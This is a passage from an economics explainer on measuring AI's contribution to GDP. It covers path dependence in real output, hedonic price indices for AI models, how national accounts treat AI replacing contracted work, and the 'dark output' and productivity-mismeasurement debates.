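Trammell agrees that accurate surveys would solve the usual problem of new goods, and that similar work could fill the gaps for home cooking, leisure or better weather. But neither would remove path dependence, which arises in the string quartet example even though every price and quantity is already known.

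Gaps in the data may still be the larger problem in practice. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* reports a study of American spending on goods between 1900 and 1990. Real consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold when measured with existing price indices, and 39-fold with better adjustment for quality. That correction is far larger than the difference Baqaee and Burstein find, between 4.3-fold and 3.5-fold growth, though the periods and products differ.

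### How much depends on the assumptions

Both of Trammell's models assume that people become satiated with each good, and the quartets example also requires the new good to grow slowly. The next table shows the rate that real output growth approaches in the long run when these assumptions change and food still grows by 5 percent a year.

| Utility from each good | Quartets grow 1% a year | Quartets grow 9% a year |
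|---|---|---|
| Limited: c/(1 + c) | 1% | 5% |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + c) | 3% | 7% |
| Square root: √c | 5% | 9% |

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and spending ends up evenly divided between the two goods. With square-root utility, spending shifts to whichever good grows faster. A new good lowers long-run growth below 5 percent only if it grows more slowly than food, and then only in the first two rows.

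Satiation seems plausible for a narrow product, as Bessen found with cotton cloth. It is harder to judge for something like medicine, where people may keep finding new uses for more treatment.

It is less certain how fast new goods will grow. Trammell acknowledges that many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, grow faster than old services such as musical performances, but gives two reasons why a future with more variety might still have slower measured growth. Researchers would have to divide their efforts among more products, and where producers learn by doing, an expensive new product may improve slowly at first because they make few units.

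The argument about research is weakest for the economy that AI might create. In its simple form, it assumes that the number of researchers is fixed and that progress on one product doesn't improve the others. But AI could multiply the number of researchers, and a better general-purpose model or robot would improve many products at once. Trammell, too, considers explosive growth in measured GDP a natural central case after full automation, though he gives much slower growth a substantial chance.

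### What real GDP still tracks

A common defence of GDP is that richer countries are better places to live by most other measures. Trammell accepts this and shows that it is compatible with the examples. Suppose output of food grows by 5 percent a year, string quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and so on, and the only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. With n goods, real output grows by 5/n percent a year in the long run. A future with five goods is better than one with only food, but its real output grows by 1 percent a year instead of 5.

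In any one year, however, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist, so they are better off. If bad harvests or recessions reduce all production in some years, GDP is also lower in those worse years. Over centuries, GDP and living standards both rise. All the usual evidence that GDP tracks living standards would therefore appear in this economy, even though choosing the future with the fastest growth would mean choosing the one with the fewest goods.

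The economists Hulten and Nakamura defend GDP differently, arguing that it measures the size of the economy while other statistics measure wellbeing. This defence works over short periods, but over long ones path dependence affects size as well, because two economies that produce exactly the same things can have different real outputs relative to a shared starting point.

### Other measures for other questions

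Returning to fixed prices would remove the path dependence, but Trammell rejects this because old prices would hugely inflate the value of anything that became nearly free, as in the example of the car that runs on caviar. Trammell doubts that any general-purpose index exists and suggests choosing a measure for each question. Energy consumption, for example, would measure how quickly civilisation is using up the resources within its reach.

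For living standards, Trammell and Jones start from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Dividing that payment by the reduction in risk gives the value of a statistical life (VSL). It equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the utility of one more dollar. Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but saving decisions indicate how fast it changes. If people discount the future at a rate ρ and can earn interest at a rate r, then

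growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − r.

The formula needs no price index, so it avoids the problem of weighting goods. In Trammell and Jones's March 2026 figures for the United States, the VSL grew by 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent, and ρ was 1 percent. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3 percent a year. Trammell and Jones estimate that it has increased more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods based on consumption.

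Those results are fragile. In the March figures, lifetime utility has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

Trammell lists one remaining use for real GDP growth, as a rough indicator of how fast the world seems to be changing. It would suit that purpose if people's attention follows their spending. Path dependence is not a defect in that case, because the same overall change can feel more or less dramatic depending on what happens along the way.

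## Adjusting the price of AI services for quality

Every index described so far needs the price of work of constant quality, and any error in that price causes an error in the measured quantity. In the two-work economy, a statistician sees only that spending on desk work fell from 50 to 5. If the price index correctly stands at 0.01, dividing 5 by the index gives 500 units. If the index misses most of the fall in price and stands at 0.5, the same calculation gives 10 units. Desk work then seems to have shrunk by 80 percent, although it grew tenfold, and AI's measured share at base-year prices is 17 percent instead of 91 percent.

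Such errors are likely because AI companies sell subscriptions or charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, rather than by the unit of desk work. They also replace their models every few months, often with much better ones at a similar price per token.

### Three models at the same price

Suppose a company releases a better model every year at $10 per million tokens, cuts each model's price to $9.50 after a year and withdraws it after two. An analyst scores each model's capability in points.

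| Model | Capability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 | $9.50 | withdrawn |
| B | 2 | – | $10 | $9.50 |
| C | 3 | – | – | $10 |

A matched-model index follows only products on sale in both periods. The only such product is model A between the first and second years and model B between the second and third, and each fell in price by 5 percent. The index therefore goes from 100 to 95 to 90. It leaves out the extra point of capability that $10 buys each year.

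The method can still capture better quality if competition forces sellers to discount old products. If models A and B both cost $10 but B is worth twice as much, nobody should buy A until its price drops to $5, which would halve the index. The method fails when sellers don't cut the list prices of old products, perhaps because customers who have built software around model A would rather keep paying than switch.

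A hedonic index instead uses all the products on sale to estimate how price depends on quality. Suppose many other companies sell large and small models, and in any given year each additional point of capability doubles the price. Getting model B for the price of model A counts as a 50 percent price cut. A one-point model would cost $10 in the first year, $5 in the second and $2.50 in the third, so the index falls from 100 to 50 to 25.

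Analysts usually estimate this with a time-dummy regression:

log pᵢₜ = α + βθᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ,

where pᵢₜ is the price of model i in period t, θᵢ is its capability, α is a constant and εᵢₜ is the part of the price that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the price gradient, or how much more sellers charge, in logs, for one more point of capability at a given time. In the example it is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The coefficient δₜ is the price level in period t for a model of constant capability, compared with the first period. It belongs to a "dummy" variable that equals 1 in that period and 0 in all others. Here δ is −0.69 in the second year and −1.39 in the third, and converting these logs back gives index values of 50 and 25.

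From one period to the next,

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

Quality-adjusted prices can therefore fall while the average posted price stays the same or even rises.

The regression estimates the value of capability from price differences between models on sale at the same time. If the analyst used only the three models in the table, β would be 0.05, because an extra point costs only 50 cents in the second and third years. The hedonic index would then fall by 5 percent a year, the same rate as the matched-model index. Hedonic methods help only if better models cost noticeably more than worse ones somewhere in the market.

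### The precedent of computers

Until 1985, the American national accounts treated the price of computers as constant. BEA then introduced a hedonic index that it had developed with IBM. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compare using a hedonic index to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box. Between 1995 and 1999, the average price of a personal computer fell by 7.7 percent a year, while BEA's hedonic index for them fell by 33.3 percent.

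Some economists suspected that this adjustment had created the productivity boom of the late 1990s. Landefeld and Grimm calculate that quality improvements in personal computers added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to real GDP growth, which had risen by 1.4 points. They also cite a study by Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms that used both methods on the same data for 1994 to 1998. Desktop prices fell by 30.6 percent a year with matched models and by 31.0 percent with the hedonic method. The results were close because sellers cut the prices of computers with Pentium I chips when the Pentium II arrived, and because the researchers had detailed quarterly data on prices and sales.

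*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a 2018 study by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that measured the quality of microprocessors by their performance on benchmarks. The official producer price index, which used matched models, understated the fall in microprocessor prices once sellers stopped cutting the list prices of existing chips.

### A hedonic index for AI

Zhu applied both methods to text and code models that companies sell to software developers. Most of the price history comes from archived web pages, which yielded 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers.

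Measuring capability was harder. No benchmark covers every model, and the best models eventually answer nearly everything on the older ones. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single scale covering 782 models, using a method from educational testing:

logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error,

where s is a model's score on a benchmark as a fraction and logit(s) is ln(s/(1−s)). The benchmark's difficulty is d, and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from both older and newer models serve as anchors that hold the scale together over time.

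From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model methods show the log price per token falling by 0.07 a year, or 7 percent. Zhu's main hedonic index falls by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (10 to 59 percent). The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, while higher capability accounts for a fall of 0.58, so the entire decline in the index comes from better models.

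The decline was also uneven. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and in both months it coincided with the release of new models. Zhu attributes 43 percent of the September drop to one small model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The index fell by about 55 percent between January and December 2025, then stayed roughly flat from January to July 2026, with a total change of +0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28). The annual rate of 40 percent is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, because it averages a year of steep decline with seven flat months.

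The result depends heavily on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scale. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, which could happen if developers trained newer models on the test questions. The table shows the annual fall in log price with and without those six anchors.

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
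|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Correction that shrinks uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models (the correlation is 0.998), but it more than halves the price decline in the last row. A price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Without those benchmarks, the models on sale gain about as much capability as before, but each unit of capability is associated with a much smaller difference in price. In the three-model example, if β were halved, an extra point would raise the price by 41 percent instead of doubling it. The index would then fall by 29 percent a year instead of 50, although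 the models would stay in the same order.

Zhu's central estimates all exceed the matched-model rate, which supports the claim that matched models miss most of the decline. The evidence on the size of the decline is much weaker, because Zhu had no spending data for the whole market and so gave popular models the same weight as those hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, weighting by use raised the annual fall in log price from 1.94 to 3.07. An index weighted by spending might therefore fall much faster than 40 percent a year, but 56 models are too few to show how much faster.

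Prices per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. A model that reasons at length before answering can cost more per task than one with a higher price per token. Zhu tried to correct for this by multiplying each price by the number of tokens the model needs for a fixed set of tests. Two versions of the index rise and one falls, and every interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that the price of a completed task fell. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months.

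### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Most other estimates come from tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score, rather than from hedonic regressions. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various scores, its estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

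In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured price as the cost of running a whole benchmark, which counts every token a model uses. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For software engineering, they had so little data that the interval runs from costs rising by almost half each year to costs falling 32-fold.

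In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

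The OECD's approach is closer to an official price index. According to Zhu, its indicators adjust for quality using the characteristics of models and providers, and combine several types of AI using assumptions about demand. By this measure, prices fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. The next table converts all these results to the factor by which prices fall each year.

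| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | each listing's own price | Jan 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | price per token at constant capability | Jan 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 across variants) |
| OECD | quality-adjusted price across types of AI | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cheapest benchmark run at a given score | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
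| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest answer at a given score | since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI | cheapest token at a given score | up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |

AI becomes about five times cheaper over three years if its price falls 1.7-fold each year, and about 2,200 times cheaper if its price falls 13-fold each year.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the gap comes from differences in how recently models first reached the chosen level of performance. When a model first reaches a score, its seller can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fall 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Researchers can therefore get almost any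 number in the table by choosing newer or older performance levels.

Tracking the price of the cheapest model does not by itself produce a tenfold fall. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year. The lowest price among models above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold a year.

Token use can also raise or lower estimates of how fast prices fall. Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, so a newer model that reaches the old score with fewer tokens lowers their price but leaves Zhu's price per token unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues say the growing token use of recent models is one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They also left out the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

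Buyers also rarely stay at one level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. A company that always uses the best model could therefore see its bill rise steeply even as the price of reaching any given score falls. Without any adjustment for quality, the price of an input token fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, or roughly by half each year, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

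The right price measure depends on the question. For a task with a fixed standard, such as drafting a simple will, it is the price of the cheapest AI system that meets the standard. This kind of price falls to 0.01 in the two-work economy. To deflate all spending on AI, a statistician needs an average price across what buyers purchase, but public data do not yet provide the weights. The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of real growth. If spending on AI grows by 140 percent a year, Zhu's main index implies that real output quadruples annually, whereas Korinek and McKelvey, who use prices at fixed performance, estimate more than twentyfold growth.

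The economist Nils Lehr raised another objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the price decline may reflect subsidies instead of better technology. That possibility is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend, but it is less of a problem for a price index, which is supposed to record what buyers pay.

### How American agencies price software

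The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the software component of the American consumer price index using matched models, without hedonic adjustment. This component fell by about 5 percent a year for 25 years. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note, report that as AI spread, it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis used the same index to deflate consumer spending on software, so the rise added about two-thirds of a percentage point to core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

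Part of the increase came from flash drives, which the index includes but BEA's spending category does not. Their prices rose by about 70 percent in those months as AI data centres bought up memory chips.

Subscription prices are harder to interpret. When companies sold software in boxes, they discounted the old version when a new one came out, so matched-model price indexes captured some of the improvement. A continuously updated subscription has no old version to discount. Many software companies also include AI features in a fixed monthly fee. If subscribers use these features more and the company raises the fee to pay for the computing, the index records a price increase, even though subscribers are getting more AI work for their money.

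Barbarino and colleagues show how benchmark scores might be used to adjust prices for quality. They compared successive models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4 percent over the period. They assumed that a quarter of this carried over to consumer software, which makes software about 10 percent better in four months, or 33 percent at an annual rate. Dividing the measured price increase by this improvement reduces it from 74 to 31 percent (1.743/1.326 = 1.31). With the flash drives removed as well, the annual rate for the whole category drops from 73 to 22 percent. If half of the improvement carried over, that rate would be about 1 percent.

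The calculation shows how much quality could matter, but the result depends almost entirely on how much of the benchmark gains is assumed to carry over to consumer software. Barbarino and colleagues have no direct evidence for this assumption, and they describe the full benchmark gains as a likely upper limit on the software's improvement.

BEA has since changed its deflator to a composite of the consumer price index for software and producer prices for games and for hosting and related services, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). The new mix is closer to what consumers buy, but changing the mix does not measure how much each product has improved. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that software deflators are often too coarse or too slow to capture such improvements, for instance when a company adds AI to an existing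 product without changing its price.

In 2026, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed a more direct remedy, which Zhu describes as experimental measures that use benchmark scores to adjust software price indices. Zhu finds that public data are already good enough to build such an index, but the results support calling it experimental because removing a few doubtful benchmarks can halve its rate of decline. Zhu recommends that agencies publish the range of results alongside the main figure, check the distances between models as well as their ranking, and collect token counts every month.

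### What a better AI price index would leave out

Benchmark points have no natural economic unit. If a model's score rises from 95 to 99 percent, it gives 4 percent more correct answers and 80 percent fewer wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might care about the first figure, and someone who wants to stop checking might care about the second. Barbarino and colleagues average percentage improvements across benchmarks, which gives no way to choose between the two figures.

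A hedonic regression avoids this problem by valuing capability at what sellers charge for it. But that value changes over time. In the version of Zhu's index that treats the best estimates as exact, the price gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period, so the same improvement counted for about half as much by the end. The gradient is also an average over the market. A better model may bring no gain to a lawyer whose AI system already drafts adequate wills, but a large gain to one whose system just missed the required standard.

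Even an accurate price index for AI would cover only the AI service, not the legal or medical work people do with it. The law firm in the earlier example pays $5 for AI drafting and charges $250 for a will. Suppose a new model is twice as good at the same $5. The AI price index halves, and the AI company's real output doubles. Clients gain only if the wills improve, for example if fewer fail in court, and that gain belongs in the price index for legal services, where adjusting the $5 cannot put it. Because the $250 already includes the $5, the adjustment only moves measured output from the law firm to the AI company and leaves the total unchanged. Similarly, a hospital might use a better model to find tumours earlier, but an index that follows the fee for a scan would show no change.

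The existing price index for legal services has more basic problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) last published its consumer price index for legal services in September 2024. BEA said in August 2026 that it had since used unpublished values, which did not meet BLS's own quality guidelines and had recently moved erratically. BEA is replacing them with a composite of producer prices for the legal services that households buy.

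## What national accounts record when AI takes over a task

Most AI services are inputs to something else, such as $5 of AI drafting that goes into a $250 will. A change in their price therefore affects GDP mainly through the price and quantity of whatever the buyer produces. When AI takes over a task, the change statisticians record depends on who buys the work and what the buyer does with the savings.

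### One contract, three outcomes

Suppose a furniture maker sells 100 tables a year to households for $1,000 each. It pays an outside firm $10,000 a year for human resources (HR) work, such as running payroll and screening job applicants. Neither firm buys anything else. The HR firm's value added is $10,000 and the furniture maker's is $90,000, so GDP is $100,000, which is what households pay for the tables.

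AI then becomes able to do the HR work with $10 of computing. An AI vendor might win the contract and charge either the old price of $10,000 or only $100. Or the furniture maker might cancel the contract and use AI itself. The table shows the result if the furniture maker still sells 100 tables at $1,000 each.

| | Furniture maker's value added | HR provider's value added | AI company's value added | Nominal GDP | All sales added together |
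|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90,000 | $10,000 | – | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Vendor charges $10,000 | $90,000 | $9,990 | $10 | $100,000 | $110,010 |
| Vendor charges $100 | $99,900 | $90 | $10 | $100,000 | $100,110 |
| Work done in-house for $10 | $99,990 | – | $10 | $100,000 | $100,010 |

Nominal GDP is the same in every row because households still pay $100,000 for their tables. The price of a table hasn't changed, so the deflator stays at 1 and real GDP stays at $100,000. Only the distribution of income changes. When the vendor charges the old price, the HR staff's wages become the vendor's profit. When the vendor charges $100, or the furniture maker does the work itself, nearly all of what had been wages becomes the furniture maker's profit.

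Competition may force the furniture maker to pass its savings on to customers. If it still sells 100 tables, the accounts look like this.

| | Nominal GDP | Deflator | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor charges $10,000 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Vendor charges $100 | $90,100 | 0.901 | $100,000 |
| Work done in-house for $10 | $90,010 | 0.9001 | $100,000 |

With either the cheap vendor or the in-house system, nominal GDP and the price of a table both fall by about a tenth, so real GDP doesn't change. Households save almost $10,000, which they can spend on other things.

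Whether real GDP grows depends on what the former HR staff do next. If they start repairing bicycles and households spend their savings on the repairs, nominal GDP returns to $100,000 and real GDP rises by about 10 percent. If they stay unemployed, the economy produces the same tables with fewer hours of work, so output per hour rises. Real GDP stays flat, which is correct because total output hasn't increased.

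### Testing the "dark output" argument

The $10,000 contract comes from *AI Dark Output*, an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. The firm uses "dark output" to mean value that AI creates but official statistics miss or badly distort. When a company replaces the contract with $10 of AI use, SemiAnalysis writes, "GDP has declined by $9,990 despite the same work being done."

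When the buyer is a business like the furniture maker, total sales can fall without a fall in value added. Here total sales fall by $9,990, from $110,000 to $100,010. But the contract was an intermediate input, so its price was already part of what households paid for tables. Nominal GDP falls by $9,990 only if the furniture maker passes on the entire saving through lower table prices, and then the deflator falls too.

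Statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide, because nobody buys them at a market price. If an agency replaces a $10,000 HR contract with $10 of AI use, the measured value of its output falls by $9,990. The deflator follows the prices of the agency's inputs, such as wages, and those haven't changed, so real GDP also falls by $9,990, even though the public receives the same service. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics as saying that this method implicitly assumes negligible productivity change. For that reason, the bureau leaves government and nonprofit organisations out of its main productivity series.

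The claim can also hold for software, because statisticians treat software as an investment and count it in GDP on top of the tables. Suppose the furniture maker had spent the $10,000 on a custom stock-control program instead of HR work. GDP would start at $110,000. If AI writes the program in-house for $10, statisticians value it at its cost, and GDP falls to $100,010. A deflator that compared the two programs would fall to 0.001 and restore the program's real value, but a program that a company makes for itself has no market price. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, see the same difficulty with AI-generated advertising, films and design work, which companies can now produce at almost no extra cost.

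Renting AI has a similar effect. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that when companies use AI through the cloud, statisticians record the fee as an intermediate input. If the companies bought equivalent software outright, it would count as investment. These exceptions matter because programming is one of the main uses of AI. SemiAnalysis cites Anthropic data from March 2026 in which computer and mathematical work took up 37 percent of tokens.

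When households use AI to do work they would otherwise pay for, the national accounts usually omit a gain rather than record a loss. If a couple writes its own will with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $1,000, the work leaves GDP, just as housework does when a family stops paying a cleaner. If the couple spends the $1,000 on a holiday and the travel industry can supply it, GDP is the same as before, even though the couple now has a holiday as well as a will.

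SemiAnalysis expects that most dark output will eventually come from work that nobody did before AI made it cheap. Its example is a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2, so people order one before every project. If a business orders the review, GDP includes the review's value only when it leads to a better or cheaper product. The missing value is also much less than $2,000 per review. Most of these reviews, like the extra desk work in the two-work economy, are worth between $2 and $2,000 to the people who order them.

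SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could substantially assist with or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in labour. It counts a task only if the evidence is at least as strong as a company's statement that it already uses AI for that task in production. It found no stronger evidence, such as a company successfully defending AI's work in court or an insurer agreeing to cover the risk. SemiAnalysis warns that the $1.5 trillion is the cost of labour exposed to AI, not missing output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

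### Why price indices for services can miss the gain

An error in the price of HR services, like one in the price of the law firm's AI drafting, would move measured output from one industry to another without changing total GDP. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) gives a real example, an official index that understated the fall in microprocessor prices. Processors go into other products, so the error affected American GDP only through exports and imports, which roughly balanced.

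The deflator for the final product matters, and many final products are services without a natural unit. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs five hours for a will. With AI, the lawyer needs one hour, so the price of the will falls from $1,000 to $200. A statistician who tracks hourly rates sees no change in price and concludes that real output has fallen by 80 percent. One who tracks the price of a complete will sees an 80 percent fall in price and no change in output. Accounts based on receipts and list prices can therefore record productivity gains if statisticians price finished services instead of hours of work, so SemiAnalysis goes too far when it writes that such accounts leave no room for those gains.

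Average fees can mislead even more. Suppose a law firm sells ten simple documents at $100 each and ten complex ones at $1,000 each, so its average fee is $550. If clients start using AI for the simple documents, the average fee rises to $1,000, and a price index based on it rises 82 percent, although the firm hasn't raised any prices. Dividing the firm's remaining sales of $10,000 by this index gives $5,500, half its original output, when the simple documents it lost made up only 9 percent. A matched-model index would avoid this mistake because it would follow only the complex documents, but it would still miss the gain to clients who now get simple documents for almost nothing.

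A deflator based on average wages has the same fault. If AI replaces junior staff first, the average wage of those who remain is higher, and the deflator shows inflation. SemiAnalysis reports that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is falling relative to the rest of the economy while their relative wages are rising. That fits the pattern, though a shortage of experienced staff could also push up wages.

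This weakness has been hard to notice because prices fell slowly. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a basic will at $400 thirty years ago and $150 before AI, a fall of about 3 percent a year. The consumer price index for legal services nevertheless rose 4.6-fold from its introduction in 1987 to September 2024. Missing a drop from $150 to $0.50 within a year would be a much larger error, and the index would probably make it, because an AI company, not a surveyed lawyer, supplies the $0.50 will.

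### Hidden gains or late ones?

Spending on AI is much easier to find in official data than its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report that American investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of the hardware was imported, so this investment added considerably less to GDP than the amount spent. Adjusted for how intensively companies used their workers and machines, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to March 2026.

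The last figure appears in the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), a study of what executives tell investors. The study searched about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls by 5,198 listed American companies between 2000 and 2025 for words such as "productive" and "efficiency". A language model then read each matching sentence in context and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left about 911,000. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker mentioned AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change had already happened.

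AI appeared in almost none of these sentences before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but in roughly 15 percent by the end of 2025. About 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI described gains executives expected. That proportion was the same in 2023 and 2025, so there was no sign of a shift from expected to actual gains.

This is some evidence against the idea that AI has already produced large gains that only the official statistics miss. A furniture maker that had replaced its HR contract with AI would know how much it had saved and would have good reason to tell investors. But earnings calls are mostly about the future, and about three-quarters of the productivity sentences that didn't mention AI were also forward-looking. The executives' optimism is no better as evidence, since they rarely tell investors that a purchase was a waste of money. The data also end in 2025, so they don't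 cover the models released in 2026.

Serdar Ozkan, who co-wrote the St. Louis Fed study, told Fortune that some things will become more abundant and therefore probably less valuable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, builds on this remark to suggest that real gains may be disappearing from the statistics because lower prices cancel them out. The St. Louis Fed's text doesn't make this argument. Lower prices reduce nominal output, but they hide a gain in real output only if the deflator misses them. Lower prices also reduce the weight of further gains in the same product, which is the Baumol effect rather than an error.

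Existing data may already include part of the gain from AI. Corrado's (2025) *Review of "Making AI Count"* cites research that attributes about half of the growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to producing and using software. That figure covers all software, so AI's share of it is unclear.

### The same argument about the internet

Economists had a similar debate about computers and the internet. Output per hour in American business grew by about 3¼ percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then growth slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points. Byrne and colleagues calculate that at the earlier pace, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24 percent, higher. Smartphones and free online services were spreading quickly during the slowdown, so some economists suspected that growth had continued and that statisticians were failing to measure it.

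Byrne and colleagues found large measurement errors, but an error that lowers measured growth in every period can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse. They corrected the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, included more kinds of intangible investment, and made rough adjustments for e-commerce, better internet access, globalisation and fracking. The corrections raised growth after 2004, but they raised growth between 1995 and 2004 by more, partly because the United States made more of its own computers then. The corrected slowdown in labour productivity was therefore slightly worse. The slowdown also affected retail, manufacturing and other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure.

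They treat most of the benefit of free services such as Facebook as something people produce for themselves, with their own time. This benefit resembles the pleasure of watching television or playing football with one's children, which GDP has never included. It can be large without making businesses more productive.

Syverson tested the same explanation in other ways, starting from an estimate that the productivity slowdown had reduced annual US output by at least $2.7 trillion by 2015, or $8,400 per person. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used a lot of digital technology. The largest published estimate of the internet's unmeasured benefits, which placed a generous value on the time people spend online, came to less than a third of the missing output. If mismeasurement in the digital industries explained the whole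 gap, their real value added would have had to grow six times as much as the official figures showed.

Syverson also compared GDP with gross domestic income, the sum of all wages, profits and other incomes, which should equal GDP in principle. If companies were paying workers to make products that the companies gave away, incomes would exceed measured output. Since 2004, incomes had exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap first opened in 1998, when productivity was growing quickly, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

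This is good evidence against assuming that AI's gains are large but hidden, but weaker evidence about how large such gains could become. Korinek and McKelvey accept the earlier findings and don't claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably affect GDP today. They argue that computers and the internet mostly complemented human work, so the activities people did with them limited the gains. AI might replace human work, starting with desk work and later, with robots, extending to other work. But cheap desk work alone would not remove the limit. In the two-work economy, hands-on work still prevents output from more than doubling.

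AI may already be producing moderate gains that GDP does not record. People often value a service at several times what they pay for it, and a gain worth 1 percent of American GDP, about $300 billion, would be less than twice the AI services revenue that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025. But Brookings points out that GDP also leaves out some of AI's harms, including cyber risk, lost privacy and damage to intellectual property.

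### What statisticians could collect

Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. If statisticians of the time had tracked what each industry bought and sold, their tables would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out. To measure the rise of the factory, they would also have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

Coyle and Poquiz expect a similar gap for AI. They also expect what Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call output-saving technical change, in which people get the same benefit from fewer purchases. An accurate medical chatbot, for instance, could spare patients a visit to the doctor and so reduce measured output. Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to begin by collecting data on which AI services companies buy and how much they spend. In British surveys, about a fifth of businesses say they use or are testing AI, but the surveys don't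 usually record how much those businesses use it.

They also recommend asking workers which tasks they do and how long each one takes, and asking companies how long a process takes. Statisticians could use customer ratings and performance benchmarks to adjust service prices for quality. Unlike GDP and industry sales, these data would show that the furniture maker in the HR example spends $10 on AI, that nobody spends time on the payroll, and that employees still get paid on time.

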